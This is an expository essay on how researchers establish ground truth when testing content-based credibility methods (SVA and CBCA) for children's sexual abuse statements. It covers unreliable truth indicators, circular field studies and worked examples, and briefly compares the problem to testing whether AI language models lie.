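# Ground truth in field studies of witness statement analysis, and in tests of AI honesty

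## What does statement analysis claim, and what would show that it works?

Statement analysis is the practice of judging, from the content of an account, whether the speaker experienced the events in it. Courts need this judgement most when a child tells a teacher that an adult has sexually abused her, the adult denies it, and there are no other witnesses, medical findings, messages or photographs. The court must still reach a verdict with only the two accounts as evidence.

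As Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016) report in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, unaided people separate true statements from false ones barely better than chance, and researchers who studied gaze, gesture and voice have found no single behaviour that occurs only when people lie. German psychologists instead studied the content of what witnesses say. Their work led to a procedure called Statement Validity Assessment (SVA). Its best-known part is Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), a scoring of the transcript.

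To find out whether the procedure works, researchers have to count its errors, which requires knowing which children described real events. Ground truth is what actually happened, and researchers check a method's verdicts against it. They can arrange the events in a laboratory, but in a criminal case they have to infer what happened, usually from evidence that is itself open to doubt. Researchers who test whether AI language models lie have the same problem, because they are uncertain what the model believes.

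### Undeutsch's hypothesis and the German courts

The German psychologist Udo Undeutsch first described SVA around 1950. He held that an account of a real experience differs in content and quality from an account of an imagined one. His colleague Max Steller later named this claim the Undeutsch hypothesis.

Günter Köhnken, another of the method's developers, supplied a psychological explanation. A truthful witness retrieves an event from memory. A liar has to invent one from general knowledge of how such events go, remember what she has invented, and add to it when an unexpected question comes. That takes effort, and the result tends to be generic, without the side details, interruptions and half-understood moments of real life. The liar also wants to look honest, so she avoids anything she thinks would give her away, such as correcting herself or admitting that she has forgotten something.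 This is plausible, but Undeutsch's hypothesis in its general form is hard to refute because it does not specify how large the difference between true and invented statements should be, at what age it appears, or how long a statement must be before anyone can detect it.

The idea gained practical importance in December 1954, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that courts must, in suitable cases, call in experts to assess children's testimony. It reasoned that experts have means of insight that a court cannot have. Austria's Supreme Court adopted the principle in OGH (1966) and added in 1969 that a court with specific reasons not to doubt a child need not appoint an expert.

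Under a rule of that kind, judges keep the clear cases and psychologists receive the doubtful ones. Niehaus and Krause (2023), who defend SVA, describe an even narrower scope in *Threats to Scientifically Based Standards in Sex Offense Proceedings*. They say experts use it only when it is one person's word against another's and there is no further evidence. Because those cases offer nothing to check SVA's answers against, researchers have to test it on other cases and hope the results carry over.

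### The three parts of the procedure

SVA begins with an interview, in which the psychologist tries to get as much information as possible from the child while influencing her account as little as possible. Next, in CBCA, a rater checks the transcript for 19 content criteria, features that psychologists believe are more common in accounts of events the speaker experienced. Steller and Köhnken compiled the list in 1989 from several older ones. *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) in Statement Credibility Assessment* (Godoy-Cervera and Higueras, 2005) presents the criteria in five groups.

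| Group | Number of content criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | 3 | logical structure, quantity of details |
| Specific content | 4 | reproduction of conversation, unexpected complications |
| Peculiarities of content | 6 | superfluous details, details reported accurately but misunderstood |
| Motivation-related content | 5 | spontaneous corrections, admitting lack of memory |
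| Elements of the offence | 1 | details specific to that type of offence |

An unexpected complication might be a doorbell that makes the adult stop. A misunderstood detail is something a young child describes correctly without understanding it, which would be difficult to make up. A spontaneous correction can be as small as changing the location from the kitchen to the hall in mid-sentence. Steller proposed that raters score each content criterion 0 for absent, 1 for present or 2 for strongly present. Other researchers record only presence or absence.

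Each of the 19 features counts in favour of truth when present, but its absence does not indicate a lie. The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1999) named fear and gaps in memory as innocent reasons for an account with little detail. Oberlader and colleagues add that a very simple event leaves little to tell, and that some witnesses do not want to go into detail. The BGH also forbade experts to set a fixed number of features that would make a statement credible. Psychologists have not agreed on such a number, or on how much weight each feature should have.

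In the remaining part of SVA, psychologists check rival explanations using a list of questions called the Validity Checklist. It covers the child's language and susceptibility to suggestion, the quality of the interviews, possible motives for a false accusation, and the fit between the statement and the rest of the investigation. The expert then considers whether someone other than the accused committed the abuse, whether a third person pressed the child into the accusation, and whether the core of the statement is true but some of the additions are false.

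That last possibility decided the case behind the 1999 judgment. A regional court in Ansbach had sentenced a man to six and a half years for abusing his adopted daughter, aged 14 when a psychologist assessed her and found her account credible. The defence criticised the psychologist's methods in detail and asked for a second expert, but the regional court refused without answering the criticisms. The BGH overturned the conviction. Its own two experts agreed that the psychologist had failed to ask whether the girl had really been assaulted but had filled gaps in her memory, and so accused the man of more than he did. The judges ruled that an expert must assume a statement is untrue until that assumption no longer fits the facts. They did not hold that the girl's account was false. The experts had in mind an account that is partly true, which a study that sorts cases into true and false cannot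 classify well.

The BGH conceded that any one of the nineteen content criteria does only slightly better than chance, but reasoned that the errors of many criteria tend to cancel when an expert considers them together. This works if the errors are independent. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras describe a study of 68 children in which Santtila and colleagues found that age and verbal ability affected the number of criteria in true and false stories alike. An articulate child will score higher on many criteria at once, and adding more criteria does not remove that error.

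Fegert, Gerke and colleagues (2025), in *Der Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ging bei der Bewertung der Treffsicherheit der Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, object on other grounds. They argue that the court borrowed its principle from statistical inference, whereas experts actually test and reject hypotheses, a procedure that doesn't average out errors. They add that Fiedler and Schmid, whose report the judges relied on, had noted that nobody had examined the principle in forensic settings. The dispute continues in Germany, where Fegert and colleagues want courts to stop calling the expert's starting assumption the "null hypothesis" because survivors of abuse experience the term as distrust. Both sides accept that the assessment is a qualitative judgement about one case, not a standardised test.

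Niehaus and Krause, who defend SVA, object that the error rates critics quote come from studies in which raters scored written statements without knowing anything about the witness or the background. Such studies test CBCA, which only checks whether someone made the story up. The objection is fair, but it also means that the available figures give no error rate for the full procedure that courts rely on.

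### How researchers measure accuracy

Any test of the method needs both true and false accounts, and a separate score for each. The hit rate on true accounts is the share that the method accepts as true, and the hit rate on false accounts is the share that it rejects. Either rate alone can mislead. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras describe an experiment in which Ruby and Brigham treated a statement as true if it contained five content criteria. The rule accepted 89 percent of the true statements, but it also accepted 92 percent of the false ones.

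A single overall percentage can hide this, because it depends on the base rate, the share of true accounts in the set. If Ruby and Brigham's rule is applied to 100 accounts, 90 of them true, it accepts 80 of the true accounts and rejects one of the ten false ones, for 81 right answers. With 50 true and 50 false accounts, the same rule gets 48 or 49 right, no better than chance. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the hit rates for true and false accounts, does not depend on the base rate. For this rule it is 0.485, where chance is 0.5.

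Many studies compare only the average scores of true and false accounts, without classifying individual accounts. They report an effect size, g, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the groups' common standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread within a group). Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. Oberlader and colleagues pooled 56 studies of CBCA and a related technique, reality monitoring, and found a g of 1.03. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would still misclassify about 30 percent of the true accounts and 30 percent of the false ones, even though the effect counts as large. The pooled figure also combines laboratory experiments with studies of real cases.

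### Laboratory lies and real cases

Ground truth is rarely a problem in the laboratory. Researchers stage an event, let half of the participants take part, give the other half a description of it, and question everyone afterwards. Or they ask each person for one true story and one invented story. They must then rely on the participant's word that the true story is true, unless they check it, as Santtila and colleagues did by asking the parents of the children they studied.

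These stories bear little resemblance to an allegation of abuse. A volunteer usually describes a single event, whereas an abused child may have to describe years of them, and the volunteer's account cannot send anyone to prison. The volunteer also tells the story only once. The girl in the Ansbach case had already told hers to her grandmother, to Jehovah's Witnesses, to the police and to a judge, and each telling may change what a witness includes. The choice of event also matters. In an experiment with 94 children, summarised by Godoy-Cervera and Higueras, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues found that CBCA scores depended more on whether the event was familiar to the child than on whether it had happened. This is a serious concern for real cases, because a child abused by one person could draw on that experience to accuse another.

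Researchers therefore also study real cases. In an archival field study, they take statements from police or court files and sort them into two groups using the other evidence in the file, such as a confession, a verdict or a medical finding. Many call the groups confirmed and unconfirmed, but an unconfirmed account only lacks support and may still be true. A false account may be an invention or a sincere false memory, and researchers can seldom tell which from the case file. The BGH held, on its experts' advice, that the content criteria cannot distinguish a true account from a suggested one, because a child who believes what she describes has no lie to construct. Counting suggested accounts as false therefore makes CBCA look worse at detecting invention than it is, while counting them as true hides the errors they cause.

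In a meta-analysis of children's statements cited by Oberlader and colleagues, Amado, Arce and Fariña found that 65 percent of truthful statements in laboratory studies, and 97 percent in field studies, met more content criteria than fabricated ones. Real abuse may produce richer accounts than staged events do. But the same gap would appear if the evidence researchers used to classify the real cases as true or fabricated was biased in favour of the method.

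Quasi-experiments take a middle course, comparing people who lived through a significant event with people who did not and who agree to pretend they did. They are only "quasi" experimental because researchers cannot randomly assign people to give birth or be in a car crash. In Berlin, Wolf and Steller recorded 15 women describing the birth of a child and 15 women who had never given birth telling an invented story, which they had prepared for a week using information brochures. They chose childbirth because, like sexual abuse, it involves pain, personal involvement and some loss of control. In an earlier study, Niehaus compared 40 children who had been in traffic accidents with 40 who invented one, matching the groups for age, sex and verbal ability. She relied on hospital records and the parents to establish which children had really had an accident.

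The truth in these studies is about as certain as it can be outside a laboratory, and the events mattered to the people who describe them. But the participants who lied still did so at a researcher's request. No one was accused of anything, and no child in the invention group had her own reason to want to be believed, or a relative who had told her what to say.

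## How far can a confession, a conviction or a retraction be trusted to show what happened?

A truth indicator is evidence that field researchers use to label an account as true or false, and it can mislead them in either direction. A false confession puts an invented account into the confirmed group, and the acquittal of a guilty defendant puts a true account into the unconfirmed group. The table lists the usual indicators and the label each one supports.

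| Truth indicator | Label | Commonest error | Independent of the child's statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | True | An innocent suspect gives in to pressure | Partly: police question him about what the child said |
| Guilty plea | True | An innocent defendant accepts a lenient deal | Partly: the offer reflects how convincing the child seems |
| Conviction | True | The court believes a false account or a false confession | Seldom |
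| Acquittal | False | The abuse happened but nobody can prove it | Seldom |
| Medical finding | True | The finding has another cause, or another person caused it | Yes |
| No medical finding | False | The abuse left no trace | Yes |
| DNA or video | True | Innocent contact explains the DNA | Yes |
| Witness | True | The witness has already heard the allegation | Only if the witness has not heard it |
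| Alibi | False | The child gives the wrong date for a real event | Partly: it tests a detail of the statement |
| Retraction | False | An abused child gives in to her family | No |
| Persistent denial | False | A guilty man denies | Yes |
| Passed polygraph test | False | A guilty man passes | Yes |

### Confessions and guilty pleas

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence that innocent people do confess to crimes. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, lists more than 3,600 people who were convicted and later cleared, and 13 percent of them had confessed. A newer European registry lists 136 cases, 37 percent of them with a false confession. In homicide cases the share rises to 23 percent in the American registry and 52 percent in the European one.

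These figures are shares of known wrongful convictions. Kassin and colleagues think nobody can calculate what share of all confessions is false, because the registries omit false confessors whom police released before trial and those who never cleared their names.

Some people volunteer a false confession, often to protect someone they love. Others give in to questioning. The most influential method in the United States is the Reid technique, in which a detective first decides whether the suspect is lying, partly from cues such as posture and eye contact that researchers have found to be poor guides. A detective who decides the suspect is lying accuses him, cuts off his denials and may describe evidence that does not exist, which the Supreme Court has allowed since 1969. The detective then offers a choice between two versions of the crime, one shameful and one understandable, and choosing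 either is an admission.

Kassin and Kiechel tested the effect of invented evidence by accusing students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. The students had not pressed it, but 48 percent signed a confession. When an accomplice of the experimenters claimed to have seen them do it, 94 percent signed. Critics rightly object that volunteers in staged exercises do not face the pressures of a serious investigation, but innocent people have also confessed in real cases. Drizin and Leo studied 125 proven false confessions, and where the files recorded the length of the interrogation, it averaged 16.3 hours. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours.

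In the 1990s, police in England and Wales adopted a method called PEACE, in which interviewers ask open questions to obtain an account and do not press for an admission. Catlin and colleagues pooled studies comparing information-gathering interviews of this kind with accusatory questioning. Accusatory questioning multiplied the odds of a false confession by 3.83 and the odds of a true one by 0.56.

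If 40 percent of guilty suspects and 5 percent of innocent ones confessed under open questioning (figures invented for illustration), a confession would be eight times as likely from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one. Applying the pooled odds ratios, about 27 percent of the guilty and 17 percent of the innocent would confess under accusatory questioning, so a confession would be only 1.6 times as likely from a guilty suspect. Researchers who use confessions to establish guilt therefore need to know how the police obtained them.

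As a safeguard, some researchers count a confession only if its content matches the child's account. But a false confession can also match if a detective who has read the child's statement passes on its contents. Garrett examined 66 false confessions from cases in which DNA later cleared the convicted person, and 62 contained accurate facts about the crime that the public did not know. Some of the confessors had picked up the details from witnesses or rumour, and others had learned them from detectives who asked leading questions or showed them photographs of the scene.

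A guilty plea is also a kind of confession, but the defendant can get a lighter sentence for it. About 97 percent of convictions in the United States come from pleas. Kassin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who faces ten years if a jury convicts him and 73 days if he accepts the offer. An innocent man might reasonably take the 73 days. Of the first 3,618 people in the American registry, 879 had pleaded guilty. In a survey of defence lawyers by Helm and colleagues, 45 percent had represented clients who pleaded guilty but whom the lawyers believed to be innocent.

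For this reason some field researchers, including teams in Utah and central England, accept a confession only if the suspect made it before plea bargaining began. Redlich and colleagues found that about 70 percent of suspects who denied the crime to police later pleaded guilty. Most of those defendants were presumably guilty, so the rule excludes many true admissions along with a smaller number of false ones. It also doesn't exclude false confessions caused by pressure during interrogation.

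Even a true confession may cover only part of the allegation. A man may admit to touching a child and deny raping her. A researcher who then labels her whole account as true assumes more than the confession established. The BGH's experts raised the same possibility in the Ansbach case.

### Verdicts

A conviction is a judgement about the evidence, and in many abuse cases the main evidence is the child's statement. The court's errors are then likely to depend on how good the statement seems. An invented account that is detailed and consistent can persuade both judges and psychologists. In Germany the judges may also have heard an expert who used SVA, and testing SVA against their verdicts would then be circular.

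Acquittals are worse indicators of what happened than convictions. A criminal court has to acquit unless the evidence excludes reasonable doubt, so an acquittal only means that the prosecution did not prove its case. If judges consider each of 100 accounts 80 percent likely to be true, they should acquit in all 100 cases. If their estimate is right, a researcher who treats these acquittals as proof that the accounts were invented will mislabel about 80 true accounts. Dropped cases are no better as indicators, since prosecutors often drop a case because they expect the child to be an unpersuasive witness.

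A verdict can also change while the facts stay the same. The Ansbach file contained a conviction until the BGH overturned it in 1999. A researcher who coded the file before then would have called the case confirmed, and one who coded it afterwards would not, although the second would have known no more about what the man did.

### Medical findings, DNA, video and witnesses

Physical evidence is more valuable than any court decision for testing CBCA because it doesn't depend on how well a child tells her story. But most abused children have none. London, Bruck and colleagues (2007), in *Review of the contemporary literature on how children report sexual abuse*, point out that fondling and many other acts leave no marks, and that most of the findings doctors make also occur in children who haven't been abused.

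The best figure for how often doctors find physical evidence of abuse comes from *Filial Dependency and Recantation of Child Sexual Abuse Allegations* (Malloy, Lyon and Quas, 2007). It covers 257 cases in a large American county where social workers had judged the abuse to be real. Doctors had reported physical findings indicative of abuse in only 19.6 percent of these cases, although about a third involved penile penetration of the mouth or genitals. The share among all abused children may be lower, because social workers accept an allegation more readily when there is a medical finding.

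Suppose that doctors make such findings in 20 percent of abused children and, to choose a low figure, in 2 percent of children who were not abused. A finding then multiplies the odds that the account is true by ten. The absence of a finding multiplies them by 0.82, which would lower a 50 percent chance to 45 percent, so a normal examination gives a researcher very little evidence that an allegation is false. Even a positive finding may show only that someone had sexual contact with the child, not who it was.

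DNA can identify the person it came from, so it can settle cases that a medical examination cannot. Its value depends on where investigators find it. In Malloy and colleagues' sample, the alleged abuser lived with the child in 77 percent of cases, and a stepfather's skin cells on a shared sofa do not show abuse. Semen on an internal swab is much stronger evidence. Analysts also have to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA, and Dror and Hampikian found that information about the case can influence the analysts' conclusions.

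A video of the act is the strongest evidence, although it confirms only the events it shows. If a child describes years of abuse and police find one recording, the recording is good evidence about one day and a reason to believe the rest. Witness evidence varies more in strength. Testimony from a passer-by who saw the assault and has never heard of the allegation is nearly as strong as video. A second child's accusation against the same man is weaker, because the children may have talked, or because he may have abused the second child and not the first.

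Researchers sometimes have evidence against an account, such as security footage that places the accused elsewhere at the alleged time. This is the best indicator of a false allegation, but children are poor at dating events. London and colleagues describe an experiment in which Friedman and Lyon staged two events for children aged 4 to 13 and asked about them three months later. Even the 13-year-olds misjudged when the events had happened. An alibi for the date a child gave may therefore show only that the date is wrong, unless the child tied the event to something that fixes the day.

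### Retractions

An abused child may have strong reasons to retract a true accusation, so a retraction is weaker evidence that the accusation was false than it seems. The accusation may send a parent to prison, and the child's mother may not want to believe it. Researchers disagree about how often children retract under this pressure.

London and colleagues reviewed studies of children who had forensic evaluations and concluded that retraction is uncommon when the abuse is real. In an earlier review, London and her co-authors argued that the samples with the most retractions were those with the most false allegations. Their main example of a low rate was a study by Bradley and Wood, who found retractions in 4 percent of cases that social services had substantiated.

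Malloy and colleagues found a much higher rate. They studied 257 cases, a random half of the substantiated sexual abuse cases that had reached the county's dependency court, which decides whether the state should protect a child from her family. They read every report in the files and counted a retraction whenever a child who had disclosed abuse later denied it explicitly and completely, whether to an official or a relative. Children retracted in 58 cases, or 23.1 percent. When the researchers counted only what children had told police and social workers, as Bradley and Wood had done, the rate was still 16.9 percent.

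Children with an unsupportive caregiver, usually a mother who doubted or blamed the child or stayed with the accused man, had 2.5 times the odds of retracting (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 5.25). Children who accused a parent figure had 2.1 times the odds (1.00 to 4.62), which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The odds fell by 8 percent with each additional year of age. Children in foster care seemed to retract less often, but this difference could have been due to chance.

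The pattern fits the idea that families press children to withdraw true accusations, but it is little help in judging an individual child. The statistical model classified 77.7 percent of cases correctly, and simply predicting that no child would retract would have been right in 76.9 percent.

False accusations could also explain the result. A mother may disbelieve her child because she knows the accusation is false, and the child may retract it for the same reason. Malloy and colleagues tested this by looking at cases with other evidence of abuse, where false accusations should be rare.

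| Cases with | Number | Children who retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence | 45 | 20.0% |
| At least a partial admission by the accused | 48 | 16.7% |
| Other alleged victims | 92 | 17.4% |
| A custody dispute | 57 | 17.5% |
| All cases | 257 | 23.1% |

If retractions came mainly from false accusations, they should have been rare in the first three groups and common where parents were fighting over custody, but neither was the case. The groups are small, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The authors also concede that some of the substantiated allegations may have been false, since social workers rely largely on the child's disclosure. Still, about one child in six retracted even when the accused had admitted something.

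Evidence from another kind of case supports the family-pressure explanation. According to *Caregiver Support and Child Sexual Abuse* (2016), Lawson and Chaffin studied children who had a sexually transmitted disease but whom nobody had previously suspected of being abused. Of the children whose caregivers were willing to believe that abuse had happened, 37 percent did not disclose any, compared with 83 percent of the children whose caregivers were not. These children came to attention because of an infection rather than an accusation, so it is unlikely that most of the sceptical caregivers were right.

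Malloy, Mugno and colleagues (2016) later matched 58 cases with a retraction to 58 without one in *Familial Influences on Recantation in Substantiated Child Sexual Abuse Cases*. They found that children retracted more often when relatives other than the caregiver said they did not believe them, and when the court received a recommendation at the first hearing to let the accused visit. The relatives' disbelief could fit a true or a false accusation, but the link between recommended visits and retractions is harder to explain if the accusation was false.

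The disputed rate strongly affects how many of the retracted accusations in a field study were true. Suppose 90 of 100 accusations are true and children withdraw 40 percent of the false ones, an invented but generous figure. If they also withdraw 20 percent of the true ones, 18 of the 22 retractions will come from children who told the truth the first time. If they withdraw only 4 percent of the true ones, as Bradley and Wood's figure suggests, the retractions will be split about evenly between true and false accusations. In either case, a retraction alone doesn't justify labeling an accusation false.

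In 28 of the 58 retraction cases that Malloy and colleagues found, the child later reaffirmed at least part of the accusation, so a researcher's label could depend on which interview comes last in the file. A researcher can reduce this risk by accepting only retractions that explain how the accusation arose and that fit the other evidence. This is sensible, but the label then depends mostly on the other evidence.

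### Denial and the polygraph

Researchers sometimes treat persistent denial by the accused as evidence against an accusation, but most guilty people deny too. In the substantiated cases that Malloy and colleagues studied, the accused had made at least a partial admission in 19.1 percent. If most of those accusations were true, denial is about as uninformative as a normal medical examination.

In a polygraph test, an examiner asks questions and infers from the person's recorded bodily reactions whether they are lying. Some American field researchers have counted a pass by the accused as a sign that the child's accusation was false. Psychologists disagree about the test's accuracy. Kassin and colleagues cite both a critique by Iacono and Ben-Shakhar and a meta-analysis of 138 data sets by Honts and colleagues, which indicates that the common form of the test can be accurate. A researcher who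 checks CBCA against the polygraph is comparing two disputed methods of detecting lies, and cannot tell which is wrong when they disagree. The examiner's beliefs can also affect the result. Elaad and colleagues found that Israeli police examiners saw more deception in the same kind of chart when they believed that the suspect had confessed.

### Why indicators do not simply add up

Since each indicator is fallible, researchers often require several, such as a confession and a conviction. These are not independent, because courts know about the confession, and so do many of the people who supply the other evidence. The conviction therefore supports the confession less than it would if the court had reached its verdict without knowing about it.

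Kassin and colleagues describe experiments showing that news of a confession can lead eyewitnesses to identify the confessor and alibi witnesses to withdraw their support. Hasel and Kassin had people watch a staged theft and choose the thief from a set of photographs. A week later they told some of the witnesses that a different person in the set had confessed, and many changed their choice to the confessor. In an experiment by Marion and colleagues, participants had been in the same room as a woman who was then accused of stealing money next door. Ninety-five percent continued to vouch for her when told that she had denied the theft, but only 45 percent did when told that she had admitted it.

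Confessions can also sway judges. Wallace and Kassin gave 132 experienced judges the summary of a case, in some versions with a confession that police had obtained under high pressure. Most judges who read about this confession recognised that it was inadmissible, but as a group they convicted more often than judges who read about no confession. Defence lawyers anticipate the effect of a confession. When Hellgren and Kassin presented them with a hypothetical case with weak evidence, 3 percent advised a plea deal if the client had not confessed, and 39 percent did if there was an admissible confession.

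The experiments use invented cases, but the files of the Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to clear wrongly convicted people, show a similar pattern. Kassin and colleagues found at least one other error in the evidence, such as faulty forensic work or a mistaken eyewitness, in 78 percent of its false-confession cases, and the confession had most often come first.

The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. The odds that an account is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so an even chance is odds of 1. Suppose that a confession is five times as common in true cases as in false ones, and that the same holds for a conviction. If the two are independent, a researcher can multiply:

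1 × 5 × 5 = 25

Odds of 25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 96 percent. Now suppose that the court convicts everyone who confesses and nobody else. A conviction is still five times as common in true cases, but once the researcher knows about the confession, the conviction adds nothing:

1 × 5 × 1 = 5

The probability that the account is true is 83 percent. In a confirmed group of 100 such cases, the researcher would expect about 4 false accounts but have about 17.

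Real cases fall somewhere in between. The correct multiplier for the second indicator is its rate in true cases divided by its rate in false cases, counting only files that already contain the first. If courts convicted 90 percent of guilty confessors and 60 percent of innocent ones, a conviction would multiply the odds by 1.5, giving odds of 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent. Nobody has measured these rates in child abuse cases, because that would require knowing which confessions were true.

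The same problem affects the unconfirmed group. When a child retracts, prosecutors often drop the case, so a researcher who counts both the retraction and the lack of a conviction may be counting one event twice. When abuse leaves no physical trace, police also have less evidence to put to the suspect, who then has less reason to confess, and the court has less reason to convict. The lack of a medical finding, the lack of a confession and an acquittal may therefore all result from the abuse leaving no trace, so they are not necessarily three separate reasons to doubt the child.

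## How does a field study end up testing a method against itself?

Most truth indicators depend to some extent on the child's statement, which researchers also score with CBCA. A study is circular if the researcher uses the method she is testing, or the statement she is scoring, to help label cases as true or false. The method will then tend to agree with the labels more often than with the truth, and she can't detect the difference from the results alone.

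A field study ends up testing a method against itself when the experts who score the statements also decide which ones are true, when raters know how each case ended, or when a detailed statement has already persuaded the police or the court whose decision the researcher uses as ground truth. Readers can often spot the first two problems in a study's methods section. The third is harder to spot because it happens before the researcher sees the case file.

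### Experts who score the statement and decide the truth

The study by Steck and colleagues (2010) is an example of complete circularity, although it was not meant to measure CBCA's accuracy. It analysed 138 reports on alleged sexual abuse, written by members of a large organisation of forensic experts in Munich about witnesses aged 5 to 62. The experts had judged 79 of the witnesses credible and 59 not credible. The credible statements met 10.0 content criteria on average and the others 2.5 (g = 3.45). A statistical model with a cut-off of six criteria reproduced the experts' conclusion in all but four reports.

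These figures could have been just as high if the experts had been wrong about half of the witnesses. The same people recorded the features and judged credibility, partly based on those features. Steck and colleagues did not try to establish what had happened to the witnesses. Their study shows only that experts use the content criteria when they judge credibility.

Although the BGH forbade a fixed threshold, the experts' final conclusions in Munich almost always matched a cut-off on the number of features they recorded. This also raises a question about how experts use the features. The researchers chose the cut-off to fit these reports, so it might do worse on new ones, and an expert who already doubts a witness may record fewer features. But the match would probably have been looser if the experts had often rejected detailed accounts because of suggestion or a motive to lie.

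This circularity is harder to recognise when researchers add outside evidence. Niveau (2020), in *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse*, asked whether credible accounts contain more sensory details, such as a smell or a pain. He began with 127 files from Geneva, in which a psychologist and a psychiatrist had assessed the child's credibility using SVA. He kept a case only if at least one other piece of evidence, such as a confession, a retraction or a medical finding, supported the experts' conclusion. This and other criteria left 62 credible and 34 non-credible statements. He then searched the transcripts without knowing the experts' conclusions, and found at least one sensory detail in 85.5 percent of the credible statements and 38.2 percent of the others.

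Niveau grouped cases by the experts' credibility decisions. When outside evidence contradicted a decision, he dropped the case instead of relabeling it. He estimated that the experts were 75 to 80 percent accurate and reasoned that dropping these cases raised the accuracy above 80 percent. That is plausible, but the remaining errors are unlikely to be random. Experts who rely on content will tend to accept detailed false accounts and reject sparse true ones, and both errors make detail look like a better sign of truth than it is.

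The study probably has the same problem, even though sensory details are not among the 19 content criteria. Sounds were by far the most common sensory detail, and most were things people had said, which CBCA already covers under reproduction of conversation. Of the 62 credible statements, 45 contained a sound, but only 17 did when Niveau left out conversations. The experts had probably taken many of the same details into account when they judged the statements.

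Niveau also built a statistical model from sensory details, five of the content criteria and the number of alleged abuse events. Its reported accuracy of 84.4 percent measures agreement with the experts, whose own CBCA scores were among the predictors. Niveau accepts that nobody has yet shown that adding sensory details makes credibility assessments more accurate.

### Raters who know the outcome

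Even when researchers use other evidence to decide which accounts are true, a rater who knows the outcome may score the statements to match it. This can happen with CBCA because raters must use judgement to score many of its features. In *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events* (Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues, 2009), two trained judges with experience of real cases independently scored the same transcripts. Their agreement on individual features was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.45 for true accounts and 0.29 for false ones. The judges' total scores agreed much better, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.77. If trained raters often disagree about whether a feature is present, one who knows that the accused confessed may score doubtful passages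 in the child's favour without noticing.

Hans-Udo Bender (1987) tried to avoid circularity by studying perjury in Germany. In his cases, a witness had given a statement that helped a defendant, often a relative, friend or colleague, and was later accused of lying. Objective evidence, such as a log of car journeys, or a later confession settled more than half of the cases. Bender compared 42 perjured statements with 53 statements by other witnesses who had contradicted them. However, he apparently scored the main set alone and may have known how the cases ended, though three practitioners scored 12 statements as a check.

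The usual safeguard is to use blind raters. Kassin and colleagues similarly recommend that forensic examiners in criminal investigations should judge the other evidence before learning about a suspect's confession.

Even if the rater is blind, the interviewer's knowledge of the case may have shaped the transcript. An interviewer who knows that the suspect has confessed may patiently ask the child for more, while one who doubts the child may stop early. The first interviewer will then get a longer account, which will probably meet more content criteria whether or not it is true. Researchers can reduce this risk by using only the first interview, as Niveau did, although the interviewer may already have heard about other evidence.

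### Statements that persuade the police and the court

A detective who hears a detailed, coherent account may investigate it more thoroughly and question the suspect with more confidence. The suspect may be more likely to confess when confronted with many details. A prosecutor may be more willing to bring the case, and the court more likely to believe the child. The researcher then finds a confession and a conviction in the file and treats both as evidence that the account is true. A sparse account is more likely to lead to a short investigation, a denial and a dropped case.

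These people only have to be impressed by the qualities that CBCA scores, such as logical structure and detail. They don't need to have heard of CBCA, and judges were weighing the content of testimony long before psychologists listed them.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher has 100 statements, 50 rich in detail and 50 thin, and exactly half of each kind are true, so detail is unrelated to truth. But the authorities find rich statements persuasive, and 80 percent of them end up confirmed, compared with 20 percent of the thin ones.

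| Statements | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Actually true | Actually false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rich | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 thin | 10 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

A researcher who tests the rule "rich means true" against these labels will find it right about 40 rich statements and 40 thin ones, an accuracy of 80 percent. The rule is actually right about the 25 rich statements that are true and the 25 thin ones that are false, which is 50 percent, or chance. The labels also produce a false effect size. If each rich statement scores 1 and each thin one 0, the confirmed group averages 0.8 and the unconfirmed group 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each. The effect size, g, is then 1.5, although the real difference between true and false statements is zero. Using blind raters and keeping SVA experts out of the study would change neither the 80 percent accuracy nor the g of 1.5.

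The example is extreme because half of the confirmed statements are false. Suppose instead that the authorities never confirm a false statement but still confirm 80 percent of the rich true statements and 20 percent of the thin true ones. The confirmed group has 20 rich statements and 5 thin ones, all true. The unconfirmed group has 30 rich statements and 45 thin ones, and 25 of the 75 are true. The rule accepts 80 percent of the confirmed statements and rejects 60 percent of the unconfirmed ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.70, although it still does no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

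A study can be partly circular even when it uses strong physical evidence, because a child who mentions a camera gives the police a reason to look for a video. Another child who was filmed but says little may end up in the unconfirmed group.

Requiring more indicators can make the problem worse. Suppose that 80 percent of rich statements and 20 percent of thin ones lead to a confession, and that the same percentages lead to a conviction. For simplicity, assume that among equally rich statements the two outcomes are independent of each other and of the truth. A cautious researcher keeps only cases with both a confession and a conviction, or with neither.

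She will have 34 confirmed cases, 32 of them rich, and 34 unconfirmed cases, 32 of them thin. The rule now agrees with the labels in 64 of 68 cases, or 94 percent, but still matches the truth only half the time. Both indicators respond to the same quality of the statement, so requiring both selects for that quality more strongly.

These calculations matter only if a false account can be rich or a true one thin. Fear or a simple event can make a true account thin, and Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues found evidence that false accounts can be rich. They used transcripts from an experiment in which Lindsay and colleagues repeatedly suggested to 45 adults that, in their first or second year of school, they had put a toy called Slime in their teacher's desk and been punished for it. The event was invented, but 21 participants came to report a full memory of it and another 7 reported images without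 a memory.

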